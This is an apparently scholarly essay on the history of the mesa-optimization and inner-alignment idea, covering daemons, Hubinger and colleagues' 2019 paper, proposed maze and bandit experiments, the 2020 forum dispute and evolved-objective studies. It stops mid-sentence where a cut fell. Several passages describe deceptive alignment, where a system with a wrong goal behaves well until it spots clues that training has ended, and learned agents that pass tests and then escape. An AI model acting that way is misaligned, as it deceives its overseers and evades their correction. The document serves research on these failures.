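On 31 December 2003 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked readers of SL4, a mailing list about future technology, why people do not reliably act to spread their genes. Dai later republished the message in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. Dai argued that two things had once led people to behave in ways that spread their genes. One was built-in desires, which birth control made easy to satisfy without having children. The other was beliefs that children picked up from adults, such as that God wants people to be fertile. Rival ideas, which spread faster after the invention of printing, were displacing these beliefs. Dai expected a superintelligent AI to get around its built-in constraints just as easily.

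In this comparison, human programmers take the place of the genes. In the later version, which is the one that applies to meta-RL, a training algorithm takes the place of natural selection. Dai's remedies were to build only one such AI, or to stop several from discussing philosophy with each other. A reader in 2003 would have had no reason to respond by training a network and examining its goals.

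Dai recalls that almost everyone, including Dai, forgot the message, and thinks MIRI probably rediscovered the idea around 2016. The distinction between inner and outer alignment seemed new to Dai when people talked about it at a MIRI workshop. If even Dai did not recognize the idea, the date it was first published is a poor guide to when other researchers could have used it.

The name "daemon" comes from *Optimization daemons*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment and other subjects. The LessWrong Wiki's page of the same name dates the article to "probably" 2016. In the article's main example, an advanced AI works hard to improve one of its internal systems. A daemon then takes over the AI and tries to maximize something that used to be correlated with the amount of free memory.

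Arbital lists four conditions, any of which would protect against daemons. The optimization could be too weak to create them, which seemed true of all systems at the time. The system being optimized could be too limited to contain one, which is probably true of a three-layer network without recurrence. The AI could understand the problem well enough to avoid it, or it could create only subagents that share its goals and safety properties.

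The second condition would have pointed a careful reader toward the networks in the 2016 meta-RL papers, because they were recurrent. But the article is mainly about an advanced AI optimizing parts of itself, and someone who pictured a daemon taking over such a system would have been unlikely to look for one in a 48-unit network playing a bandit game. Hubinger and colleagues later treated an ordinary training algorithm as the base optimizer, and said they hoped to replace the "daemon" framework because it was potentially misleading and made people think of humans.

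### Taylor's and Christiano's questions

Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's machine learning agenda, wrote two posts about daemons in February 2017, three months after the first papers on recurrent meta-RL. The first post, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can design the rocket itself, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but also carries robots that serve the aliens' goals.

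Taylor wanted to know why the agent would ever get a better rocket by asking the aliens, since it does all of their thinking itself. In a small formal model, the reason is that the aliens know something the agent does not. A rocket design is a string of bits, and it works only if its hash begins with 100 zeros. A hash is a scrambled version of a string that anyone can calculate but nobody can predict. Finding a working design by trial and error would take about this many attempts:

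$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

Checking a proposed design takes only one calculation. The aliens already know two designs that work, one harmless and one treacherous, and they offer the treacherous one. The agent accepts it because it cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery.

If the agent knew everything the aliens knew, it could ignore their advice and choose the harmless design. Taylor found it odd to suppose that an ideal agent would lack facts its own simulation had worked out, so ideal agents might have no daemon problem. In the second post, twelve days later, Taylor thought this probably did not hold in general. A maximally efficient agent would have some daemons and spend part of its resources on an "immune system" against them, much as whales need defenses against cancer.

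Taylor also worried about the resources these defenses would require. If an agent consists of subagents that have subagents of their own, and every level uses 10% more resources for security, the overhead multiplies. Over 20 levels, resource use would grow by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. This concern is about the theoretical limits of efficient agents, and training a bandit network would do little to resolve it.

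Paul Christiano came closer to real networks in February 2018, in a post about guaranteeing that a powerful system never fails catastrophically, even in rare situations. One method is to search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. Christiano's objection was that some failures will always be too hard to find. Suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. If the search finds them one after another, the time needed for the first N is:

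$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} 2^n = 2^{N+1} - 2$$

A day of searching would find 15 failures, and a whole year would find only 23.

Christiano also considered looking inside the network. If aliens had used human evolution to breed mathematicians and tested only whether the humans solved the problems they were given, the humans might have passed every test because they expected to die if they refused, then stopped as soon as they could escape. The aliens could have found this out in advance by examining the humans' thoughts. Christiano argued that a network trained by gradient descent can only be intelligent in ways that it exercises during training, so researchers might find signs of a dangerous failure by studying how it handles ordinary training data.

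This post comes closest of all these texts to suggesting an experiment on a trained network, and a researcher could have applied its method to a meta-RL agent. But Christiano was looking for guarantees about much more capable systems, and described the post as an outsider's view of techniques that others worked on.

In May 2018, Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. These circuits consist of simple logical operations, such as AND and OR. Suppose a circuit predicts someone's behavior accurately, but only after working out whether accurate prediction serves its own goals. Replacing that reasoning with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that predicts equally well and can never decide to mislead anyone. So the smallest circuit should not contain that reasoning.

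This is hard to turn into a proof. The obvious approach is to show how to build a smaller circuit from any daemon, but the daemon's reasoning could be encrypted so well that no efficient procedure could separate it out. Christiano did not think the question mattered much in itself, since realistic training methods favor simple solutions as well as ones that need little computation. He hoped that working on it would produce concepts for more important problems.

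Shah (2018) summarized the question for a wider audience that same month in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, a digest of alignment research. Shah thought daemons were unlikely in the neural networks of the time but possible in larger ones. He also noted that the vast majority of current research would not solve the problem, because the problem comes from the training process rather than the training signal. This is nearly the distinction between inner and outer alignment that Hubinger and colleagues published a year later.

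By then people at MIRI, OpenAI and Berkeley had all discussed daemons in writing, so the field had both the idea and a name for it, but these had not reached everyone. The literature review by Everitt and colleagues, also from May 2018, does not discuss daemons.

### Private drafts

Published texts probably make ideas look newer than they were. In *why is so much discussion happening in private google docs*, Wei Dai observed that draft articles on AI safety often drew ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, the field's main public discussion site. Some commenters almost never wrote in public. Dai got access to a couple of important unpublished drafts only after hearing about them by accident and asking for an invitation. Other participants preferred private drafts because they could choose their critics and make mistakes without leaving a permanent record.

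None of them mentioned a draft about daemons, so the discussion shows only that researchers in the field often worked in private. The acknowledgments in *Risks from Learned Optimization* are better evidence. Hubinger and colleagues thank 14 people for comments on earlier versions, including Christiano, Shah and Jan Leike. Christiano and Leike had both run deep RL experiments on safety, so at least two people with the right skills knew the concept before June 2019, though it is unclear how long before.

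The list does not include Ortega, Rabinowitz or Krueger, whose papers from spring 2019 came closer to the missing experiment. They may have heard about the concept another way. But if they had not, researchers could get fairly close to the experiment without knowing the concept.

### What the 2019 definition did and did not provide

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal search. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which guides this search, from the "behavioral objective", which an observer with perfect methods would infer from the system's behavior. Even a brick has a behavioral objective in this sense, so inferring an objective from a network's behavior does not show that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

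The paper also describes conditions that should make mesa-optimizers more or less likely. Besides memory and varied tasks, one is pressure toward short solutions. Suppose a maze requires 10,000 left or right turns in no particular pattern. Writing them down takes 10,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze may be much shorter. Training that favors short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze.

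However, a short solution does not have to involve search. In any maze whose walls are all connected, a person can get out by keeping one hand on the wall, without comparing routes. The compact strategy that the bandit networks learned could likewise have been a rule of thumb rather than a search.

The training method also affects whether mesa-optimizers appear. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can only reach a search procedure if partial versions of that procedure are already useful. Penalizing slow computation should discourage search, because a network runs faster if it learns good habits during training instead of searching each time. But the same penalty could make any mesa-optimizers that appear more likely to have the wrong goal, since a simple substitute for the real objective is often quicker to calculate.

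A researcher could use these conditions to decide where to look for mesa-optimizers, but not to recognize one. For example, a network might play a two-armed bandit by calculating a score for each arm and pulling the arm with the higher score. On a generous reading of the definition, it searches through two possible outputs for the one that does best on an internal objective. But an image classifier also calculates scores and picks the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers are generally not optimizers. They acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer" and that networks are difficult to interpret, so it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

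Hubinger explained the purpose of the definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast. Two networks can behave identically in training and differently afterward, so researchers cannot tell from behavior in training which one a training method is more likely to produce. Hubinger argued that they need to know what each network looks like inside and whether the method favors that kind of structure. He agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that gradient descent selects mainly for behavior and that people knew very little about the insides of networks. The definition was therefore more useful in 2019 for theorizing about training than for measuring a network.

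The paper's examples were more useful to an experimenter. In one, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent gets a reward when the lamp is on. An agent whose goal is to press the button will behave identically to one whose goal is light. A researcher could tell them apart by disconnecting the button from the lamp and providing another way to turn the lamp on. This test doesn't require knowing whether either agent searches.

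### The link to meta-RL

Arbital, Taylor and Christiano do not mention recurrent meta-RL in their texts on daemons. Hubinger and colleagues do, but only briefly, giving the two 2016 papers four sentences in their section on related work. They report that Wang and colleagues "claim" to have produced a network that implements its own optimization procedure, based on the network's ability to handle very varied environments without retraining. They also report that Duan and colleagues claim to have trained a reinforcement learning algorithm that itself does reinforcement learning. They conclude that this kind of research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of any in machine learning.

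Hubinger and colleagues are less cautious in a footnote near the beginning of the paper. They write that Duan and colleagues and another group "demonstrate" that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, and they use this to suggest that training alone might one day produce a network that plans, without programmers building in the planning steps by hand as they had so far.

The weaker wording is easier to defend, since a network can learn without searching for anything. "Closest to producing" also implies that these networks had not yet clearly produced a mesa-optimizer.

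This link is the part of "the concept" that was most plausibly missing before 2019. People who worried about daemons wrote about ideal agents and circuits, while people who trained recurrent networks wrote about bandits and dopamine. Awareness of the link also spread slowly after the paper appeared. A dispute on the Alignment Forum in August 2020 suggests that many alignment researchers still did not know the 2016 papers well.

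### The experiments proposed in 2019

If the missing concept had been the main obstacle, experiments should have followed the paper fairly quickly. Proposals for experiments did follow quickly. By early September 2019, Hubinger, who was doing research at OpenAI with Christiano as a mentor, had published *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of five projects open to anyone.

The first of them is very close to the missing experiment. Researchers would train an agent that receives its previous reward as an input, preferably one whose network has memory, and then change the reward it sees during testing. If the agent keeps pursuing the original reward, training has built the goal into it. If it switches to the altered signal, it has learned to get its goal from its environment.

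The network that Wang and colleagues trained in 2016 already had memory and took its previous reward as an input. Anyone with a copy could have run a version of this test by reversing that input, giving the network a 0 for every win and a 1 for every loss. On a bandit whose arms pay out with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, this input would average 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. The network would presumably settle on the worse arm, since the reward input was its only evidence about which arm was better. Hubinger did not mention the 2016 networks in his proposal, even though he had helped write the paper that linked them to mesa-optimization.

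Later in September Hubinger described in more detail the experiment he most wanted someone to run. An agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the exit. In the test, the maze is larger and the arrow is no longer at the exit. An agent that gets lost has failed to generalize, but one that navigates skillfully to the arrow has kept its abilities while pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger considered this the essence of an inner alignment failure. The mazes were only an example. He wanted an environment natural enough that the result would not look rigged, with few enough substitute goals that researchers could test for each.

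Rohin Shah had recently written a similar proposal at CHAI, but wanted a more realistic setting, such as the video game Minecraft, to convince machine learning researchers. He also expected that an agent trained on small mazes would more likely than not fail completely on larger ones. Hubinger thought the agent had to search, since otherwise it would have no objective that could generalize wrongly. Shah disagreed, because he thought learned habits that looked nothing like search could also carry over to new situations.

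A few days after Hubinger's proposal, Matthew Barnett suggested a simpler environment. An agent moves around a maze collecting keys, and it gets a reward each time it uses a key to open a chest. Every chest uses up one key, so with K keys and C chests the highest possible reward is:

$$R_{\max} = \min(K, C)$$

In training there are only 3 keys for 10 chests, so the agent can earn a reward of at most 3. Finding keys is the hard part because the agent will run into chests anyway, so it might learn to value keys for their own sake. In the test there are 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least 7 of the keys are worthless. An agent that crosses a large maze to collect keys while ignoring the chests is competent but has the wrong goal. Barnett proposed comparing the agent with two programs, one written to collect keys and one written to open chests, to see which it resembled more.

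Results came much more slowly than proposals. Researchers did not publish results from the keys and chests experiment until 2021, about two years after *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Shah had no plans to work on his proposal soon, and Hubinger was looking for other people to run his. As with earlier experiments, researchers gave other work priority over both proposals.

This delay weakens the explanation considerably. If Hubinger and colleagues had published in November 2016, together with the first recurrent meta-RL papers, and later work had followed at the same pace, the first results would have arrived around the end of 2018. The record for 2016 to 2018 might then look almost as empty as it does now. Earlier publication might have changed how the field saw meta-RL networks, and someone at OpenAI or DeepMind might have tried a small bandit experiment. But after June 2019 researchers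 had the concept and knew its link to meta-RL, and they still did not rush to examine the networks that the paper had called the closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

### Whether the definition had to come first

Ngo's view that progress depends on new concepts supports the first premise, that nobody would have thought of the experiment without the concept. Someone who thinks of a trained network as simply "maximizing reward" has no reason to ask which signal it follows, so the bandit experiment with the flashing light seems obvious only in hindsight. The burst of proposals in September 2019 also suggests that a clear account of the problem makes experiments easier to invent.

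But an experimenter did not need the full definition. MIRI's 2016 agenda already contained the story of the tank classifier that had learned to judge brightness. A reader who combined that story with Arbital's article could have designed Barnett's maze, or the bandit with the light. They needed to suspect that a learned procedure might follow the wrong signal, and to test it where the right and wrong signals would lead to different behavior, and they could do both without settling what counts as search.

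*Open question* had predicted something like this. Christiano named the vagueness of terms such as "daemon" and "optimization" as the first and most serious difficulty, but he expected work on the problem to produce better concepts, not to require them first. Later events partly confirmed this. Once people began to design experiments, they focused on whether an agent stays competent while its goal goes wrong, which they could observe. Hubinger and colleagues had described this pattern as one consequence of mesa-optimization, and it became the main thing experimenters tested.

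Readers of Barnett's proposal went through the same change. One asked why it mattered whether the agent was searching internally, since the danger came from competent behavior with the wrong goal. Another doubted that collecting keys would prove the agent was a mesa-optimizer, because its policy might be too simple. This reader still wanted the experiment, to have "a concrete agent to disagree about".

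## Explanation four: toy systems were thought unable to show objectives

Hubinger and colleagues said they included no experiments in their 2019 paper because they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed then. They thought that producing one in an existing system would probably require an artificial setup, and that it would then be hard to show that the result was a mesa-optimizer. If alignment researchers already thought this in 2017, they had a reason not to experiment on meta-RL networks, regardless of their skills.

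This reasoning combines three doubts that a person could hold separately. Training might be too weak to produce an optimizer in a small system. A small network might contain an objective that nobody could identify. Or researchers might identify an objective but learn little from it about advanced AI. People voiced these doubts at different times, and a doubt voiced in 2020 cannot by itself explain why nobody ran an experiment in 2017.

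### Whether training was strong enough

The doubt about strength assumes that training produces an optimizer only under very strong optimization pressure, and that training a small network on a small task does not apply enough. Arbital's article on daemons said the pressure was too weak in "seemingly" all current systems, not just small ones. If the article does date from 2016, this doubt existed throughout the period. Rohin Shah similarly called daemons unlikely in the neural networks of the time in his newsletter in May 2018.

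Arbital's wording does not rule out experiments, though. The condition is that optimization be "knowably and reliably" too weak, and Arbital acknowledges that current systems might not meet the "knowably" part. Training a small network and examining it would have been one way to find out whether they did.

Arbital's example of a safe design, a three-layer network without recurrence, does not cover meta-RL either. Such a network could have almost a trillion neurons, more than ten times as many as a human brain, so its safety comes from its few layers and lack of recurrence, not its size. Of Arbital's reasons for confidence, only weak optimization could apply to a recurrent bandit network, even one with just 48 units.

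A rough calculation suggests that the optimization was not obviously too weak. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, with one bit for each time a process halves the set of possible solutions. Wang and colleagues trained their network on two million pulls, and each pull returned a win or a loss, which is at most one bit, so the rewards supplied at most two million bits. The real figure was probably far lower, but a program that plans ahead on a two-armed bandit might fit into 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. This does not show that gradient descent could find such a program, only that the number of bits does not rule it out.

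The nature of the task gives a better reason to doubt that toy systems could show objectives. Hubinger and colleagues point out that developers usually use far more computation to train a model than to run it, so it makes sense to do most of the optimizing during training and give the model well-tuned rules of thumb. In their example, simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network doesn't need to search. But they suspect that a network without built-in search would have to learn something like it to play chess well.

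Like tic-tac-toe, a two-armed bandit can be played well with simple rules. Scoring rules such as UCB do nearly as well as the best known methods, so a researcher in 2017 could reasonably have expected a network trained on bandits not to search. But a network that didn't search could still have learned to follow the wrong signal, such as a flashing light, instead of the reward.

### Whether anyone could identify an objective

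If having an objective depends on what happens inside a network, and a network without one could behave like a network that has one, then researchers could not tell from watching a network play whether training had given it an objective. They would have to interpret its activations, and in 2017 they could do this only for simple variables.

A well-read alignment researcher could have put this doubt together by 2018, because parts of the argument were already available. Hubinger and colleagues took their bottle cap example from an August 2018 blog post by Daniel Filan. They cite a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for the point that an agent's behavior generally fits more than one reward function.

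Other researchers thought they could make progress by studying behavior alone. In May 2018, Orseau, McGill and Legg, two of whom worked at DeepMind, proposed a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent (*Agents and Devices*). They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things by their mechanics and others by their beliefs and desires, depending on which works better. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

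The method compares two sets of descriptions. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly acts well to achieve it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then after the observer has seen the actions y:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y) = \frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y) + M_d(y)}$$

Here $M_g(y)$ is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to those actions, and $M_d(y)$ is the same average for the device descriptions.

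Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four colored balloons. The device explanation was that the triangle chose each move based on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, and the agent explanation was that its goal was to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each average probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. Each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

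| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Changed its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 or 92.1 |

The circling triangle had about a four in a billion probability of being an agent, and the triangle heading straight for a balloon had about a one in a thousand probability of being a device. In the last row, an observer who allows for changes of goal gets 30.3 and concludes that the triangle is an agent, while one who assumes a fixed goal gets 92.1 and concludes that it is a device.

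Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, since they define agency relative to an observer. They would also call a system an agent even if it does not search. Their example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. Hubinger and colleagues would call it an optimizer only if it searched internally.

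The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves, so this was not a test of a trained network. But the method would have been easy to apply to a network playing a bandit. Suppose the network is described as either "repeat the last winner" or "maximize reward", with a 5% chance of error under each description. Whenever the two predict different pulls, the network's choice multiplies the odds in favor of the description that predicted it by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Three such pulls favoring the same description multiply its odds by 6,859.

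The people who could have made this connection were in contact with each other. Orseau and colleagues say their paper grew out of a 2016 workshop on agency. They thank Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, who had just written the gridworlds paper, and Joel Leibo, a co-author of the 2016 meta-RL paper by Wang and colleagues. So it is unlikely that everyone at DeepMind avoided the question because they thought it was hopeless.

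### The dispute of August 2020

The first long argument among alignment researchers about what meta-RL networks show took place in August 2020, after Adam Scholl posted notes on the Alignment Forum about an interview with Matt Botvinick. Botvinick directed neuroscience research at DeepMind and had worked on both the 2016 and the 2018 papers. In his account, his group noticed that a recurrent network had acquired a learning algorithm that nobody had designed. The group concluded that this happens whenever reinforcement learning trains the weights of a system with memory on a series of similar tasks.

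Scholl read this as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization, and as tentative evidence that training tends strongly toward it. Scholl found the result alarming, but also thought it odd that people do not regularly suffer catastrophic conflicts between the two levels of learning if the brain works the same way, as the 2018 paper proposed. The post became one of the highest-rated in the forum's history.

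Rohin Shah replied that the result followed from the basic theory of partially observable problems. A bandit player cannot see the payout probabilities, so successful training has to produce a network whose choices depend on past rewards. Shah thought this was no stranger than a Pong player watching the ball, and considered "learning" just another name for this dependence on past rewards.

He then separated two meanings of "mesa-optimization". If it means that the weights encode a search algorithm, the bandit results are almost no evidence for it. This follows from the rule for updating odds:

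$$\frac{P(\text{search} \mid \text{adapts})}{P(\text{no search} \mid \text{adapts})} = \frac{P(\text{adapts} \mid \text{search})}{P(\text{adapts} \mid \text{no search})} \times \frac{P(\text{search})}{P(\text{no search})}$$

A network that plays new bandits well has to adapt to them whether or not it searches. Adaptation is therefore about as likely with search as without it, so seeing the network adapt barely changes the odds that it searches. If "mesa-optimization" instead means any learning without weight changes, one more example should not change anyone's mind, because Shah expected such learning in every intelligent system that deep RL might produce.

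Shah was more worried about the forum than about Scholl. He thought readers either did not know the theory, had voted for whatever supported their side, or had believed the post without checking. Others replied that even machine learning experts often know little reinforcement learning, and that harsh criticism might discourage people from sharing such results.

Evan Hubinger agreed with Shah that the result was not new, and that it was not really evidence about mesa-optimization because it gave no evidence about what happened inside the network. He had voted for the post anyway, to encourage people on the forum to engage with academic research. He pointed out that the 2019 paper had deliberately taken no position on whether existing systems were mesa-optimizers.

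Scholl had not known that the 2019 paper discussed the two 2016 papers, and asked how Hubinger could call such work the closest to producing mesa-optimizers but deny that it was evidence for them. The two statements are compatible. Meta-RL networks have memory and train on varied tasks, which should make search more likely, so they are a good place to look for it, but their bandit scores don't show whether they search.

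Scholl also answered that the DeepMind researchers had published machine learning papers before, so it was strange that the result had surprised them if it was obvious. Shah conceded that this was evidence against his view. Scholl added that he found it hard to imagine how a network could quickly find its way out of a maze without doing something that deserves the name "search". Shah replied that on such a broad definition any generally intelligent system would be a mesa-optimizer, so again there would be nothing to learn from one more case.

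Scholl's most direct evidence was an experiment that seemed to show a network planning ahead. Scholl credited it to OpenAI, but it was the two-step task of Wang and colleagues, who had warned that a network could produce the same pattern without planning.

Scholl also argued from the 2018 theory of the brain, in which one learning system trains another. People clearly search for solutions, so if that theory is right, larger versions of the same design might come to search too, even if bandit networks do not.

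Another reader, Nevan Wichers, suggested that the network might follow a very simple rule, such as usually choosing whatever had earned the most over the last ten steps. The writer Gwern answered that this rule would be suboptimal and would need only one unit to track the winner, whereas many units in the trained networks changed during play. According to Gwern, meta-RL researchers usually argue that the network tracks everything relevant it has observed, as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. A fairly simple rule can then turn those beliefs into choices.

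This is a good answer to Wichers, but it doesn't support Scholl's reading, because a network that keeps accurate beliefs and applies a simple rule to them is not searching.

### Three agents facing one bandit

Readers of the dispute had at least three different agents in mind. Suppose that each of them faces a bandit with two arms, whose payout probabilities could be anything between 0 and 1:

- The **repeater** pulls the same arm again after a win and switches after a loss.
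- The **tracker** estimates each arm as (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2) and pulls the arm with the higher estimate.
- The **planner** starts from the same estimates, but works through every possible continuation and makes the pull with the highest expected total.

An experimenter can give all three the same history, for example one in which the left arm has won five of nine pulls and the right arm is untried. The estimated chance of winning is then 6/11, or about 0.545, for the left arm and 1/2 for the right. With one pull remaining, the tracker and the planner both choose left.

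With two pulls remaining, it is worth finding out about the right arm. If it wins, its estimate rises to 2/3 and the planner stays with it. If it loses, the planner goes back to the left arm. The expected totals are:

$$\text{right first: } \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{6}{11} = \frac{73}{66}, \qquad \text{left first: } 2\cdot\frac{6}{11} = \frac{72}{66}$$

The planner therefore pulls right, while the tracker still pulls left. The repeater considers only the most recent pull, so it gives itself away after a loss:

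| Pulls remaining | Most recent pull | Repeater | Tracker | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | Left | Left | Left |
| 1 | Loss | Right | Left | Left |
| 2 | Win | Left | Left | Right |

A researcher could give the same choices to a network trained on games of different lengths, as long as its inputs included the number of pulls remaining. If the network chose left in the second row, it would not be a repeater, and if it also chose right in the third row, it would not be a simple tracker either.

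But a tracker could make all the planner's choices in the table without looking ahead. It would only need to add 0.05 to its estimate for any untried arm, except on the last pull, so that it scored the right arm at 0.55 and chose it. More tests would rule out this rule, but a researcher could always construct a more complicated one that passed them. To show that the network plans, someone would have to look inside it and find, for example, that it represents the results of pulls it has not yet made.

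Now suppose the experimenter swaps wins and losses in the reward the agents see, as in the reversed-input test described earlier. The left arm really wins with probability 0.8 and the right arm with probability 0.2, so the agents see the right arm win 80% of the time.

The tracker and the planner soon pull the right arm almost every time and earn a true reward of about 0.2 per pull. The repeater leaves the left arm after 80% of its pulls there and leaves the right arm after 20%. In the long run, its share of pulls on the right arm is:

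$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2} = 80\%$$

It sees an average reward of 0.68 per pull, but its true reward averages 0.32, less than the 0.5 it would earn by pulling at random. So all three agents follow the shown signal at the expense of the true reward. The repeater does this without estimating, planning or representing an objective, so the same behavior in a trained network would not prove that the network had an objective.

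Even for the planner, the test doesn't determine what the objective is. The objective might be to make the signal show a win, or it might be to get the true payout, with the signal serving only as evidence of it. Because the signal and the payout always matched in training, and the planner has no other information about the payout, it would choose the same arm under either objective.

The test does show which input the learned procedure treats as success, at least when the signals differ. In the terms that Hubinger and colleagues introduced, this is evidence about the behavioral objective, not the mesa-objective. That evidence would have been enough for the missing experiment, which was meant to find out what the network pursued. Researchers who doubted that they could identify objectives had good reason not to announce the discovery of a mesa-optimizer, but this doubt gave them little reason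 to avoid training the network.

The dispute may also suggest why skilled researchers had not taken an interest in these networks earlier. Shah, who had learned reinforcement learning as a doctoral student at Berkeley, saw nothing in the bandit results that needed explaining. He relied on theory much older than 2016, so other safety researchers with similar training could have reacted the same way when the first papers came out. One person's reaction in 2020 is weak evidence about what others thought in 2017, but it fits the possibility that safety researchers saw nothing special in meta-RL, and so chance and ordinary priorities kept them away from it.

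### Whether a toy result would carry over

The remaining doubt is about how much a positive result would be worth. Hubinger and colleagues consider deceptive alignment among the most dangerous failures. In deceptive alignment, a capable system with the wrong goal works out that it is in training and behaves well until training ends. They suggest that it could recognize the end from small clues, such as running for longer than it ever did in training or seeing the factors of a number that nobody could have factored at the time of training.

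A bandit network has too few inputs to learn that it is in training, so it cannot be deceptive in this sense, and finding no deception in it would have taught researchers nothing about larger systems. The doubt about toy systems is reasonable for deception, but it is less convincing for a network that follows the wrong signal, because a network can do that without understanding its situation.

MIRI argued in 2014 and 2018 against relying on tests and on current kinds of system. Those arguments are related to this doubt, but they are about whether a safety method that works now would still work later. Someone could accept them and still want to see a small network acquire the wrong goal, since that would support MIRI's warnings.

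The objection that a demonstration might look contrived is closer to the doubt that toy systems could show objectives. But it appears in the 2019 paper's remark about artificial setups and in Hubinger's and Shah's proposals that September, all of which came after the period in question.

In an August 2020 follow-up to Scholl's post, Abram Demski of MIRI took nearly the opposite view. Demski became more worried that learned goals would cause problems in practice, but also saw some good news. If such problems appear in moderately capable systems, they will not surprise machine learning researchers, and there may be time to find countermeasures.

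Participants in the discussion pointed out that this hope also depends on researchers understanding the cause of a problem they see in a small system, and then fixing that cause instead of covering up the symptoms. This is a more careful form of the doubt, because those who hold it accept that a small system can display the problem and question only what people would do about it.

There is also direct evidence that many experimenters did not share this doubt in 2017. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had urged researchers to study accidents in the systems they already had. DeepMind's safety researchers built environments much simpler than the Atari games their colleagues were using. They evidently thought they could learn something about advanced AI from an agent on a grid of a hundred cells or fewer.

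## Experiments that test whether small systems can show learned objectives

Long before 2016, researchers had examples of small systems acquiring objectives that differed from what the process that shaped them selected for. In these early examples, programmers had built a separate component to hold the objective. Later experiments found unintended goals and planning in networks that had no component designed for either.

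The experiments have produced three kinds of findings. In learned learning, a trained system improves at a new task while its weights stay fixed. In internal planning, a system works out what possible actions would lead to before it acts. In the third kind, a different goal, a system competently pursues something other than what its training rewarded. A system can have any one of these without the others. For example, a bandit network can learn without planning, and an agent that just runs to the right can have a different goal without doing either.

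### Agents that inherit a goal

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, gave each of their simulated animals two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned what the animal sensed into one number, E, for how good its situation was. The animal inherited this network and could not change it. The action network chose where to move, and during the animal's life it learned to repeat moves that raised the evaluation:

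$$r_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$$

The animals lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Natural selection was the only outside feedback. In later terminology, selection was the base optimizer, and the evaluation network held the objective that selection had produced. Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together kept populations alive better than either did alone.

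Ackley and Littman also described an effect they called shielding. Animals that inherit good behavior don't have to learn it, so a bad evaluation network can persist without greatly reducing their number of offspring. Good behavior can then hide a bad objective, which is close to the problem Hubinger and colleagues raised about trained networks in 2019.

The original paper reported no statistical tests and left out many of its settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. Each trial ended when the whole population had died or after 2,000 steps.

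| Agents | Average length of a trial, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination again lasted longest, but the inherited goals can account for only part of its advantage. The agents in the second row inherited nothing, so their evaluation networks were presumably arbitrary, yet they outlasted agents with fixed networks by 109 steps, compared with 170 for the full version. The remaining 61 steps could come from better goals or from better starting behavior.

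Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, pointed out that Ackley and Littman had made the evaluation fairly easy, because the evaluation network received the animal's health and energy directly. Batali and Grundy tried worlds that gave no such hints. In one, the state was four binary digits, and each of four actions flipped one digit. A state with two 1s raised an agent's fitness by 1, a state with more than two lowered it by 1, and other states had no effect.

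In some of these simulations, the agents evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning. The evaluations also tended to contain systematic distortions, which could improve the agents' behavior, for example by making an important feature of the world easier to learn. So the outer process sometimes favors a learned objective that differs from the outer one, in which case the difference isn't a mistake that more training would remove.

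### Rewards that work better than the designer's own

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, measured how much such a departure can help. Their agent moved around a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry, and each meal prevented hunger for one step. Drinking did not raise fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and each drink prevented thirst for about ten steps on average.

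The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 different reward functions, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents live for 75,000 steps. Many of these functions led to higher fitness than rewarding fitness itself did. The best one was:

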